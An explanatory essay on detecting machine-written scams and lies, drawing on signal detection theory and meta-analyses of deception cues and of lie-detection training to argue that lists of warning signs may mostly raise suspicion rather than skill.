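# Can people be trained to spot machine-written deception, or does teaching them the signs backfire?

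## What does it mean to spot machine-written deception?

Machine-written deception is text that a language model produces and someone uses to mislead a reader. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing and then composes fluent prose on request. OpenAI made one available to anyone with a web browser when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of these deceptions are older than language models. They include phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access), fake product reviews, and impersonation of relatives, employers or well-known people. Swindlers did all of this by hand for years. Now a swindler with poor English, or with thousands of targets and little time, can get clean, individually tailored text for almost nothing.

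The usual defence against machine-written deception is a list of signs. Banks, consumer groups and newspapers publish such lists on the assumption that people who know what to look for will judge better. There is some reason to doubt this, since in decades of psychology experiments people have distinguished lies from truths at rates not far above chance.

Lists of warning signs disagree with one another, and some contradict themselves. In *AI scams get smarter*, published in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News in July, Varghese (2026) wrote that the old advice to look for poor spelling and awkward grammar was going out of date, and quoted Subhajeet Singha, a researcher at the security company Acronis, as saying "Urgency is now the red flag, not grammar." Tom's Guide's *AI scams are getting harder to spot* offers seven signs, including urgent requests, payment by gift card, and messages that are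 "a little too polished". *How Can AI Make Scams Harder to Detect?* (2025), from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American organisation that helps victims of identity crime, warns that typos and odd phrasing have become less reliable clues, but later tells people to look for "slightly unusual phrasing". Anyone who followed the last two lists would suspect a message for reading too well and also for reading slightly badly, and could end up suspecting many honest messages.

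*How Do I Tell If an Email Was Written by AI?*, an article on the computer-help website Ask Leo!, advises readers to judge an email by what it asks them to do, whoever wrote it. It mostly leaves the question in its title unanswered, though it says perfect prose is "perhaps a sign" of AI writing for now.

### Two judgments

Ask Leo! draws a distinction that most of the lists blur, between an authorship judgment, which is about whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and a deception judgment, which is about whether a message is meant to mislead, whoever or whatever wrote it. Machine-written text here means text that a language model produced wholly or mostly, so an email that someone ran through a spelling checker does not count. People and machines both commonly produce text that is meant to mislead and text that is not.

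A bank clerk who notices a strange payment might type a two-line warning asking the customer to ring back today. The message is honest and written by a person, but it is urgent and may well contain the words "We noticed unusual activity on your account", which Tom's Guide gives as an example of generic phrasing that deserves scepticism.

Readers can doubt the sincerity of a machine-written message even when its content is true. *Should AI write your work emails?*, from the EU research news service CORDIS, describes a survey in which employees read versions of a manager's note congratulating a team that had met its goals, written with varying amounts of AI help. They generally found the AI-assisted versions polished and professional, but only 40% to 52% thought a supervisor who relied heavily on AI was sincere, compared with 83% for one who used it lightly.

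Honest machine writing is also plentiful. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that about 18% of consumers' financial complaints, 24% of company press releases and 14% of press releases from international organisations were machine-written. The method, from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), compares word frequencies in text from before ChatGPT with those in text that a model has modified. It estimates the share for a whole collection, with an error below 3.3%, but does not classify individual documents. The data end in 2024, and the share has very probably risen since. Exclaimer's *AI is creating a trust gap in American business email* (2026) found in a 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults that 65% used AI in some part of their communications, though Exclaimer sells email software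 and "some part" includes a lot of light editing.

Fake reviews are the obvious example of human-written deception. Rings of people buying, selling and swapping reviews were part of the evidence behind the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which prohibited the trade in fake reviews. The rule's definition of a fake review does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. A review is fake or false if the reviewer does not exist, never used the product, or misrepresents their experience of it. FTC staff have told businesses that the rule does not ban all AI-generated avatars in marketing, and that an avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. On that definition, a customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a true account of a hotel stay has not written a fake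 review, but someone who invents a stay and types it out by hand has.

*Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes a machine-written lie. On October 6, 2026, Russ Poldrack, who had published a book, received an admiring email from a Gmail address under the name of David Epstein, a best-selling nonfiction author. The greeting, "Hi, Poldrack", was a bit odd, but the rest of the message made sense, and Poldrack answered it in earnest in case it was real. Poldrack became fairly sure only later in the exchange that no human was composing the replies. The lie was that Epstein had sent the email, so the scam would have been the same if a person had typed every word. A fan letter that the real Epstein had asked a chatbot to draft would not have been a scam.

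### What knowing the author is worth

Suppose someone could make the authorship judgment perfectly. How much would that help with scams? Some invented numbers give a feel for it.

If 1% of the messages a person receives are scams, that 1% is the base rate of scams. If machines also wrote 80% of the scams and 50% of the honest messages, then 10,000 messages contain 100 scams, 80 of them machine-written, and 9,900 honest messages, 4,950 of them machine-written. Of the 5,030 machine-written messages, 80 are scams, or about 1.6%. Learning that a message is machine-written therefore raises the chance that it is a scam from 1% to 1.6%, and more than 98% of machine-written messages are honest. Learning that a person wrote the message lowers the chance to 20 in 4,970, or 0.4%.

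Machine authorship is 1.6 times as common among scams (80%) as among honest messages (50%), so finding it multiplies the odds of a scam by only 1.6. Because those odds start out small, they remain small. If only 1% of honest messages were machine-written, the same discovery would raise the chance of a scam to about 45%. Machine authorship therefore becomes a weaker warning as more honest people use chatbots.

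Measured figures are hard to use in this calculation because they come from different collections and different methods. Researchers at Columbia Engineering estimated that AI generated 51% of spam in April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which an attacker poses as a boss or a supplier to redirect a payment. Compared with the 24% estimated for company press releases, the spam figure gives a ratio of about two. The figure for business email compromise gives a ratio below one, which would make machine authorship weak evidence that a message is honest. These ratios are unreliable because press releases are not emails, the dates differ, and a lot of spam is advertising that deceives no one. Still, even the direction of the evidence is less certain than the popular advice implies.

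A false claim of authorship is sometimes part of the deception, though. A letter of condolence, a message from a daughter, or a personal note from a famous author implies that a particular person wrote it, and signs of a machine are evidence against that. The same arithmetic covers these cases. In a channel where honest people use language models for, say, only 5% of their messages, discovering that a message was machine-written would raise the chance of a scam from 1% to about 14%. This is why Poldrack's growing suspicion that the correspondent was not human was good evidence. The same suspicion would have been poor evidence that an invoice or a delivery notice was a scam. How much machine authorship reveals depends on how often honest senders of that kind of message use language models, and a general list of signs doesn't include that information.

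### Suspicion and skill

Each item on these lists is a cue, an observable feature, such as a word choice or a spelling mistake, that people take as a sign of lying or of machine authorship. Cue validity is how strongly the feature is actually associated with either one. The em dash is a cue to authorship. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words of web text at the start of 2023 and 11.2 at the start of 2026, but cautioned that an em dash alone proves nothing about a particular page. A demand for gift cards is a cue to deception. Tom's Guide presents polish, a cue to authorship, as a cue to deception. Even if polish identified machine text perfectly, the calculation above limits how well it could identify deception.

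Testing whether a list of cues helps people requires terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. The target is what a judge is trying to spot, which may be a lie, a scam, or a machine-written text, depending on the judgment. Flagging a target is a hit, and flagging a non-target, such as an honest or human-written message, is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of targets the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets the judge flags.

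In signal detection theory, every message produces some suspicion in the reader. Scams produce more on average, but some honest messages look more suspicious than some scams, so the reader has to adopt a cut-off, called a criterion, and flag whatever exceeds it. The results then depend on sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reader tells scams from honest messages, meaning how far apart the two ranges of suspicion lie. Response bias is the reader's general readiness to flag messages, which depends on where the cut-off sits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard the separation of these two as the theory's main contribution to psychology. One of their examples is hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also leads them to report more things that never happened. Unless researchers measure sensitivity and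 bias separately, they cannot know whether hypnosis improves memory or just makes people readier to say that they remember.

The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"), and the usual measure of bias is c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. The point is measured from the middle in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. In an example from McMaster University teaching notes, a judge has 75% hits and 10% false alarms. The z values are about 0.68 for the hits and −1.28 for the false alarms, so d′ is 0.68 − (−1.28)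 = 1.96.

The formulas come from treating honest messages and scams as two overlapping ranges on a scale of suspicion. The average honest message is at 0, the average scam is at d′, and both ranges have a spread of 1. If the cut-off is at x, the share of honest messages above it is the false-alarm rate, so x = −z(false-alarm rate). The share of scams above it is the hit rate, so x = d′ − z(hit rate). Setting these equal gives the formula for d′. The neutral cut-off is halfway between the averages, at d′/2, and c is x minus d′/2. A c of zero means no leaning either way, a negative c means a readiness to flag messages, and a positive c means a readiness to let them pass. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell scams from honest messages at all.

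Now suppose that a group of people takes a course on spotting scams, and their hit rate rises from 70% to 84% while their false-alarm rate rises from 30% to 50%. The hit rate alone would make the course look successful. But sensitivity, d′, has barely changed. It was 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05, before the course and 0.99 − 0, or 0.99, afterwards. Meanwhile, c has moved from 0 to −0.5. The group has become more suspicious without getting better at telling scams from legitimate messages, and could have got the same result by deciding to flag more messages, without learning any cues. The table compares them with a group that did improve and with the perfect judge of authorship from the earlier calculation, who flags everything that a machine wrote. All the figures are invented, and the last two columns assume 10,000 messages, 100 of them scams.

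| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Scams caught | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70 | 2,970 |
| After it, more suspicious | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 84 | 4,950 |
| After it, more able | 84% | 30% | 1.52 | −0.24 | 84 | 2,970 |
| Perfect judge of authorship | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 80 | 4,950 |

On the numbers in the bottom row, someone who can always tell whether a machine wrote a message, and who treats machine authorship as the sign of a scam, judges scams less accurately than people who have not yet taken the course. This contradicts at least some of the expectations behind the popular advice.

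The hit rate alone does not distinguish the suspicious group from the skilled one. A study that tests people only on scams therefore gives almost no evidence of skill, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on signal detection calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. Percentage correct is safer but still misleading. The entry compares two imaginary people in a test of memory for faces, one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in how readily they say yes.

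Real judges can lean the other way. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 participants classified 146 emails each. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.3, so the participants were fairly good at telling the two kinds apart and somewhat inclined to judge emails legitimate. Even so, if 1% of their messages outside the laboratory were phishing and they judged in the same way, only about one flag in sixteen would be correct.

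None of these measures is perfect. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if both ranges of suspicion are bell-shaped and equally spread. They add that the equal spread is often doubtful and that yes-or-no answers give no way to check these assumptions. A small change in d′ after training, like the drop from 1.05 to 0.99 above, is too little to base a conclusion on.

### How training could backfire

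Teaching people the signs could do harm in three ways, and a study that rules out one may give no evidence about the others.

Training could make people more suspicious without making them more skilled, as in the invented course. Whether this is bad depends on what people do after they flag a message. In the table, the more suspicious group catches 14 extra scams but raises 1,980 extra false alarms, or about 141 for each scam. If a flag leads only to a quick check through another channel, that may be acceptable to someone who stands to lose their savings. Radiologists adopted a similar two-step process after they found that differing response biases partly explained why they disagreed about the same X-rays. They learned to examine all the images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. If people respond to a flag by immediately deleting a job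 offer or accusing someone, 141 false alarms per extra scam caught is far too many.

Teaching people the signs could also reassure them when the signs are missing. A reader who has learned that scams contain spelling mistakes may conclude that a message without them is probably fine. The Columbia researchers found that attackers use AI mainly to remove typos and grammatical errors while keeping their old strategies. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants who didn't know the study concerned AI-generated phishing rated real phishing emails from an industry archive as clearly more suspicious than harmless emails. But on average they rated machine-written phishing emails aimed at a particular individual as less suspicious than the harmless ones. Trusting their suspicions more would not help people catch such emails. A lesson about machine style has the same weakness, since a reader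 who associates danger with smooth, impersonal prose may relax at a chatty, misspelt note from a human swindler.

Finally, teaching people the signs could hurt honest writers. False alarms can harm writers even when nobody accuses them, as may have happened to the managers whose employees doubted their sincerity. There is also no reason to expect the harm to be spread evenly, because cues of style single out people who write in a certain way. Someone writing in a second language may be suspected for odd phrasing if she writes unaided, and for excessive polish if she asks a language model to correct it.

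## Do lies leave reliable signs?

A list of signs can help people only if the signs are valid. Most of the evidence on whether lies leave signs comes from experiments with human liars, and much of it predates ChatGPT. In the usual experiment, a researcher asks volunteers, often students, to describe an opinion or an event truthfully or falsely. Other volunteers, with no training or equipment, then decide which statements are lies.

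Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, the earliest from 1941, with 24,483 judges. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 47% of the lies and accepted 61% of the truths. The average d′ was 0.24, against about 1.9 for the people who sorted emails in the NEST-Phish experiment. The pooled rates imply a c of about 0.17, a slight bias towards believing statements. If only 1% of statements were lies and people judged them as accurately as in these experiments, about 1.2% of the statements they flagged would be lies, so a flag would be almost uninformative.

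Accuracy varied little from one experiment to another, and people who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else. Judges did better when they had access to the words. Those who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, those who only heard the speaker 53%, and those who had both picture and sound 54%. In direct comparisons, judges who read a transcript also did better than judges who watched silent video.

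Most people still look for signs in the face and body. In *A World of Lies* (2006), the Global Deception Research Team asked 2,320 people in 58 countries how they could tell when someone was lying. About 64% said that liars avoid eye contact, the most common answer in 51 of the countries. Nervousness came second, at 28%. The belief about eye contact is at least as common among professionals. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* (2020) cites a survey in which 73% of 99 British police officers named averted gaze as a cue. Very few of the 2,320 people mentioned confessions. But when other researchers asked American students how they had discovered a particular lie, the students mostly recalled confessions, physical evidence and information from third parties, usually obtained some time after the lie.

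### Why anyone expects signs

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, uses the name "cue theories" for a family of rival accounts that share one line of reasoning:

1. Lying is psychologically different from telling the truth.
2. The difference leaks into behaviour that other people can observe.
3. An observer who knows what to look for can therefore detect lies, though only with some probability.

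Researchers disagree about what gives liars away. The psychologist Paul Ekman points mainly to emotion, such as guilt or the fear of being caught. Aldert Vrij, also a psychologist, emphasises mental effort, since a liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent. In another theory, the emphasis is on the liar's deliberate attempts to seem honest. Ekman expects signs to appear only if the stakes are high, and Vrij thinks that an interviewer usually has to make the interviewee's task harder before they appear.

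Levine objects that these conditions protect the theories from being disproved. If an experiment finds no cues, a supporter can reply that the stakes were too low, and often the only evidence for that is the absence of cues. I don't see the same problem with the premise itself, which some researchers reject outright.

DePaulo has argued that people tell small lies every day with little guilt or strain, and that truth-tellers want to make a good impression too. Bond and DePaulo's results fit this view. When speakers had a strong motive to be believed, judges believed them 53% of the time, against 57% for other speakers. Across the whole literature, that motive did not make lies easier to tell from truths. In the 20 studies that varied motivation directly, though, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated, as Ekman would predict.

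### How strong the signs are

Researchers usually express the strength of a cue as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average lie and the average truth on that feature, divided by the standard deviation. It is on the same scale as d′, so it also limits how accurate someone using only that cue can be. If lies and truths are both normally distributed on the feature with equal spread, and half the statements are lies, the highest possible accuracy is the share of the standard normal curve below d/2.

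DePaulo and colleagues (2003), in *Cues to deception*, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many had only a weak link to lying or no discernible one. The table shows eight of the cues that researchers had studied at least ten times. A positive d means that liars show more of the cue, and the last column applies the ceiling just described.

| Cue | Studies | d | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
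|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Foot and leg movements | 28 | −0.09 | 52% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Seeming uncertain | 10 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |

On this evidence, the most widely believed sign of lying has no validity. Counting details is about as good as any cue in the table, and a person who did it perfectly would still be wrong 44% of the time.

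Even these figures may be too high, because cues have tended to weaken as evidence has accumulated. Levine compares the 2003 results with a 1981 synthesis. The d for vocal pitch fell from 2.26, enough for a judge to reach about 87% accuracy on pitch alone, to 0.21. The d for dilated pupils fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Within the 2003 data, the most-studied cues also tended to have the smallest effects.

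Published studies probably exaggerate some cues to deception, partly because small studies are published mainly when they find an effect. Suppose that a cue has a true d of 0.1, and that many researchers each compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. With groups that small, a difference has to be about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so every significant result exaggerates the cue at least sixfold. If journals publish mostly significant results, the first few papers will make the cue look impressive. Luke (2019) simulated this kind of process in *Lessons From Pinocchio* and concluded that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

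### Signs that work in one study

Individual studies still find strong cues. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples in which researchers combined two or more cues to predict who was lying. The predictions were right about 68% of the time on average. Reaching that accuracy with independent cues, each as strong as the number of details in a statement, would take about ten of them, and researchers have not found that many in any synthesis. In a typical study, most of the predictive power came from a single strong cue.

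In Hartwig and Bond's samples, lies were also about equally detectable whether or not the liars were students, had a strong motive or felt strong emotion. This counts against cue theorists' claim that signs of lying depend on such conditions. DePaulo and colleagues, by contrast, had found that cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed.

Levine's explanation is that the strong cue differs from study to study. Part of the problem is overfitting, which means tuning a prediction to the accidents of one set of data. If a researcher measures ten cues in 100 interviews, a statistical program will choose the weights that best separate lies from truths in those interviews. Even ten worthless cues would, on average, account for about 10% of the variation, a multiple correlation of roughly 0.3. Hartwig and Bond's average was 0.52. Applying the same weights to new interviews would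 test for overfitting, but Levine complains that researchers seldom do this.

Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, studies with more cues would have predicted lies better, and they did not. Some cues seem to be real but specific to particular speakers or situations. After a training experiment in 2005 gave results they could not explain, Levine and colleagues went back to their recordings of two people who had each told four truths and four lies. Three of the four cues they had taken from earlier research did separate the lies from the truths, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The two speakers also differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths. Hesitation is similarly inconsistent. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* describes some experiments in which liars said "um" and "uh" more often than truth-tellers, some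 in which they said them less often, and others with no reliable difference.

This matters for anyone who writes a list of signs, because a sign may have identified most of the lies in one experiment, or most of last month's scams, and still be useless or misleading elsewhere.

### Weak signs or wrong ones?

Two common explanations for why people detect lies so badly are that they look for the wrong things, such as averted eyes, and that there is little to find. If the first is right, a better list of signs should help. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgments that rest on uncertain cues.

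The model puts the speaker on one side, the judge on the other and the cues between them. Each cue has a correlation with actual lying (its validity) and another with the judge's verdicts (how much the judge in effect uses it). For the number of details the two correlations are −0.20 and −0.37, so judges are right to distrust vague stories, and put more weight on vagueness than it deserves. Leaving out a remainder term, the judge's accuracy, itself expressed as a correlation, is a product:

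accuracy ≈ predictability of lying from the cues × match between valid cues and used cues × predictability of verdicts from the cues

Suppose that cues predict lies with a correlation of 0.3 and people's judgments with a correlation of 0.8, and that the match between valid and used cues is 0.9. Accuracy is the product of the three, about 0.22, which is close to the average that Bond and DePaulo found. A perfect match would raise it only to 0.24, whereas lies that were twice as predictable would raise it to 0.43. These inputs are invented, but they resemble the pattern that Hartwig and Bond found. The match was already very strong, and they concluded that the main limit was the weakness of the cues.

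People do not seem to judge lies the way they say they do. Most believe that liars avert their eyes, but eye contact correlated only −0.15 with actual verdicts that someone was lying, while an impression of incompetence correlated 0.59 and an impression of ambivalence 0.49. *Strong, but Wrong*, a study of lay people and police officers, suggests incorrect beliefs as one possible reason for poor detection, but the beliefs people report in a survey may have little influence on their judgments.

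Hartwig and Bond expect lie detection to improve more from widening the differences between liars and truth-tellers than from telling lie-catchers which cues are valid, which weakens the case for teaching lists of signs. But their analysis uses averages. If a cue points one way in one setting and the opposite way in another, its average validity will be close to zero. A judge who knew the particular setting well could still do better than that average suggests, but a general list does not provide that knowledge.

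### Lies in writing

Emails and reviews have no voice or face, so any signs of lying must be in the words. Hauch's *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015) combined 44 studies in which computer programs counted 79 linguistic features. Compared with truth-tellers, liars showed more signs of mental load, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events, and used fewer words for seeing, hearing and feeling. The average effect was small, and most effects depended on circumstances such as the kind of event and the writer's personal involvement. Hauch considered the programs far from ready for use in real cases.

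The meaning of a cue can depend on how it is measured. Listeners in the 2003 synthesis found liars slightly more uncertain than truth-tellers, but in Hauch's studies truth-tellers used slightly more words of uncertainty. The first measure is an overall impression and the second is a word count, so a list that said only "liars sound unsure" would hide the difference. Cues can also vary by culture. *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (2017) found that lying changed the use of pronouns and details differently among Black African, South Asian, White European and White British participants.

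Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked whether text alone contains usable signs of deceptive intent. They counted a text as a lie if it contradicted what the writer believed, even if it was factually true. In the later versions of their experiment, each participant saw ten statements on everyday topics, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps, and picked the one they believed most strongly. After explaining why they believed it, they wrote one argument for the statement and another for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

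The researchers tested about 2,800 texts in German and English, including an earlier German collection. None of the linguistic features they examined had a statistically significant correlation with lying in any of the three collections. Classifiers they trained on the texts, and language models they simply asked to judge them, did little better than chance.

On four older English collections, some of the same methods did much better. The best classifier scored nearly 0.8 out of 1 on a set of opinions about subjects such as euthanasia, where guessing would score about 0.5. But the useful features changed from one collection to the next. A word-based measure of "authenticity" was associated with truth in the collections of opinions but with lying in a set of personal plans. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier success came from how researchers had gathered the texts.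 In some collections of reviews, for example, the honest ones come from real customers and the fake ones were commissioned separately, so a program could learn to tell the two groups of writers apart without learning anything about lying.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their own experiment. Nothing serious was at stake, and the lack of significant cues may reflect the task or the choice of features. Participants argued against their own views for a small bonus, which is close to a debating exercise. The researchers think this may be why they found no significant cues, since a liar trying to persuade uses the same techniques as an honest advocate. Scam emails are also attempts to persuade, but their writers have much more to gain.

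### The case for verbal content

Many researchers accept that gestures and gaze are nearly useless for spotting lies but think people's words are a better guide. Hauch calls language probably the most promising source for telling liars from truth-tellers. Consistent with this, Bond and DePaulo's judges did no better than chance when they watched silent video, and the number of details was among the stronger cues in the 2003 synthesis. Hauch also cites a synthesis of 18 studies of children's statements, in which almost all of 19 content criteria had medium to large effects. Forensic psychologists in several countries use these criteria to assess testimony.

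More recent support comes from software. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 synthesis of 3,653 machine-learning models that were right 74.4% of the time on average, well above human judges. Much of this work rests on the theory that memories of real events contain sights, sounds, places and times that invented accounts lack. On that view, the camel experiment was a poor test, because an argument about camels does not describe anything the writer experienced.

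This is a fair reply for witness statements, and perhaps for hotel reviews. It is weaker for phishing emails, which typically don't describe an experience. The 74.4% average also leaves open whether a program trained on one kind of lie would recognise another, and Velutharambath and colleagues' comparison gives some reason to doubt it. Neither side has shown that ordinary readers can use a short list of verbal features to detect lies in the variety of messages they receive.

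### When a machine drafts the lie

Suppose someone who has never stayed at a hotel asks a chatbot for an enthusiastic review. The person may feel guilty or find it hard to invent a convincing stay, but the chatbot chooses the words. It has no fear of getting caught, and inventing a noisy lift takes it no more effort than describing a real one. The psychological difference in the first step of the cue theories therefore exists only in the person who gave the instruction. The second step fails almost completely, because little of that person's emotion or effort passes into the text. An observer may still notice signs that a machine wrote the review, but an honest guest could have used the same chatbot, so these signs help only in judging authorship.

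Explanations that depend on memory hold up a little better, because a false review still isn't based on a real stay, whoever writes it. But a chatbot can supply as many sights, sounds and room numbers as the user wants, so the amount of detail is no longer much of a guide. Honest writers may also blur the difference by having a chatbot smooth out the particular, slightly disorganised details that would have marked their accounts as genuine. This is an inference from how the cues are supposed to work, since the studies in the syntheses concern human liars. It fits with Pfründer and colleagues' finding that a language model was better than people at making lies look true to lie-detection software, but worse at making truths look like lies.

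Theories that don't rely on leakage are weakened much less when a machine writes the lie. In truth-default theory, Levine argues that people generally have the same motives whether they lie or tell the truth, and that better detection comes from a message's content and context. Extra detail can even help readers detect a lie. If a fake review mentions a rooftop pool, a reader can check the hotel's floor plan, and this works equally well whether a person or a chatbot made up the pool.

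## Does teaching people the signs of lying make them better judges?

If the signs of lying are as weak and changeable as they seem, teaching people to look for them should help only a little. Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests the same, because by their figures people already rely on roughly the right cues. Psychologists have tested the question directly since the early 1980s. In a typical experiment, one group of volunteers gets a short lesson and a control group gets none. Both groups then watch recordings of people, usually half of whom are lying, and judge who is telling the truth. The lesson may be cue training, which gives people a list of signs to look for, or feedback training, in which they judge examples and learn after each one whether they were right.

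### Three syntheses

Frank and Feeley published the first synthesis of these experiments in 2003, covering 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained group from 11 published studies. Levine gives the average accuracy as 54% for untrained judges and 58% for trained ones, and the effect size as d = 0.41. Here d is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group, unlike the d of a cue, which describes statements. A gap of four percentage points and a d of 0.41 imply a spread of only about ten points, so a respectable-looking d can mean very few extra right answers. Levine compares the gain to getting 12 answers right out of 20 instead of 11.

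Driskell (2012) synthesized 16 published studies with 2,847 trainees and found a slightly larger effect, d = 0.50. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies, eight of them unpublished, with 3,614 participants in total. They found a smaller effect, g = 0.33 (g is d corrected for small samples). With a standard deviation of ten percentage points in accuracy, that is a gain of about three percentage points.

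The smaller figure is probably the better one. Hauch and colleagues found 13 comparable studies that Driskell had left out, with an average effect of 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A crude average of these and Driskell's 16 studies, at 0.50, is 0.31, so the missing studies could account for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates. Published studies also had larger effects than unpublished ones, 0.37 against 0.20.

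Results varied widely across the 30 studies. In ten, the trained group did worse than the untrained one, though the gap was statistically significant in only two. Results varied even for the same method. The Reid Technique is an interrogation method that thousands of American police officers learn each year. Lessons based on it produced the worst result in the collection when judges watched interviews about a mock crime, and one of the best when they watched interviews with suspects in real thefts.

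### Skill or suspicion?

In Frank and Feeley's collection the gain came entirely from lies. Trained judges caught 55% of the lies, against 49% for untrained judges, but they accepted only 56% of the truths, against 58%. Levine reads this as a sign that training mainly makes people more cynical. (The two trained rates average 55.5%, which is less than the 58% overall figure, probably because only some of the studies reported lies and truths separately.)

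The formulas for d′ and c provide a check on this reading. Lies are the target, so the false-alarm rate is the share of truths that judges called lies, which was 42% without training and 44% with it.

Untrained: d′ = −0.025 − (−0.202) ≈ 0.18, and c = −½ [−0.025 + (−0.202)] ≈ 0.11

Trained: d′ = 0.126 − (−0.151) ≈ 0.28, and c = −½ [0.126 + (−0.151)] ≈ 0.01

Levine is right that trained people were readier to call a statement a lie, but they were also slightly better at telling lies from truths. Both changes are small. If the judges had only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 53% of the lies and accepted about 54% of the truths; if they had only become more skilled, they would have caught 51% and accepted 60%. On these figures, about four points of the six-point rise in lies caught came from suspicion and two from skill.

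"Cynical" is a strong word for the trained judges, whose c of 0.01 is almost exactly neutral. Untrained people lean towards belief, and training removed that lean. This is an improvement in a laboratory where half the statements are lies, but outside the laboratory a neutral cut-off makes judges extremely suspicious. If 100 of 10,000 statements were lies, the untrained judges would catch 49 lies and wrongly flag 4,158 truths. The trained judges would catch 55 lies and wrongly flag 4,356 truths, or 33 extra false alarms for each extra lie caught.

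Hauch and colleagues' larger collection has the same pattern. In the 11 of its 30 studies that reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 and on truths by 0.06, and the second figure could easily be zero. If training had increased only suspicion, accuracy on truths should have fallen by about as much as accuracy on lies rose. It did not fall, so the trained judges probably gained some skill as well. Hauch and colleagues could not measure the shift in suspicion directly, because most of the studies did not report how often judges answered "lie".

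### Lessons in worthless signs

If trained people spot lies better than untrained people, the lesson may have taught them something, or it may just have made them watch more closely and trust less. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving another group placebo training, which teaches signs that have nothing to do with lying. Levine, Feeley and three other researchers published a series of such experiments in 2005.

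In the first experiment, one group learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. A placebo group learned four cues that earlier research had found irrelevant, and a control group learned nothing. The placebo group did best, the control group came second, and the group taught the supposedly valid cues did worst. The placebo group's lead did not reappear in a second experiment.

When the researchers coded the behaviour in the recordings, they found that most of the "valid" cues to lying were associated with telling the truth, so the lesson had misled anyone who applied it properly.

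For the final experiment, the researchers used the coded recordings to write a new lesson. It taught only signs that separated the lies from the truths in the material the judges were about to see. Judges with no training were right 50% of the time, those given a meaningless placebo lesson 56%, and those given the new lesson 58%. Even with training fitted to the test material, judges did only two points better than those given the placebo.

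Both trained groups also called many more statements lies than the untrained group did (d = 0.81), and they improved only on lies. But suspicion alone cannot explain a rise in accuracy from 50% to 56%. When lies and truths are equally common, a judge who is right half the time has a sensitivity of zero, so calling more statements lies loses as much accuracy on truths as it gains on lies. The placebo group must have told the two apart slightly better, perhaps because any lesson makes people process messages more carefully, which is the idea the researchers had set out to test. The rise could also be luck, since the recordings had only two speakers and the extra suspicion may have happened to fall on the right statements.

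The evidence from other studies favours luck, though not strongly. Hauch and colleagues pooled five comparisons in which people received either a placebo lesson or false feedback. The average effect was 0.15, and it fell to 0.03 without the final experiment of 2005. Five comparisons are not many, but if placebos generally do nothing, placebo effects cannot explain the 0.33 average for real training. Levine's essay does not mention this point in training's favour.

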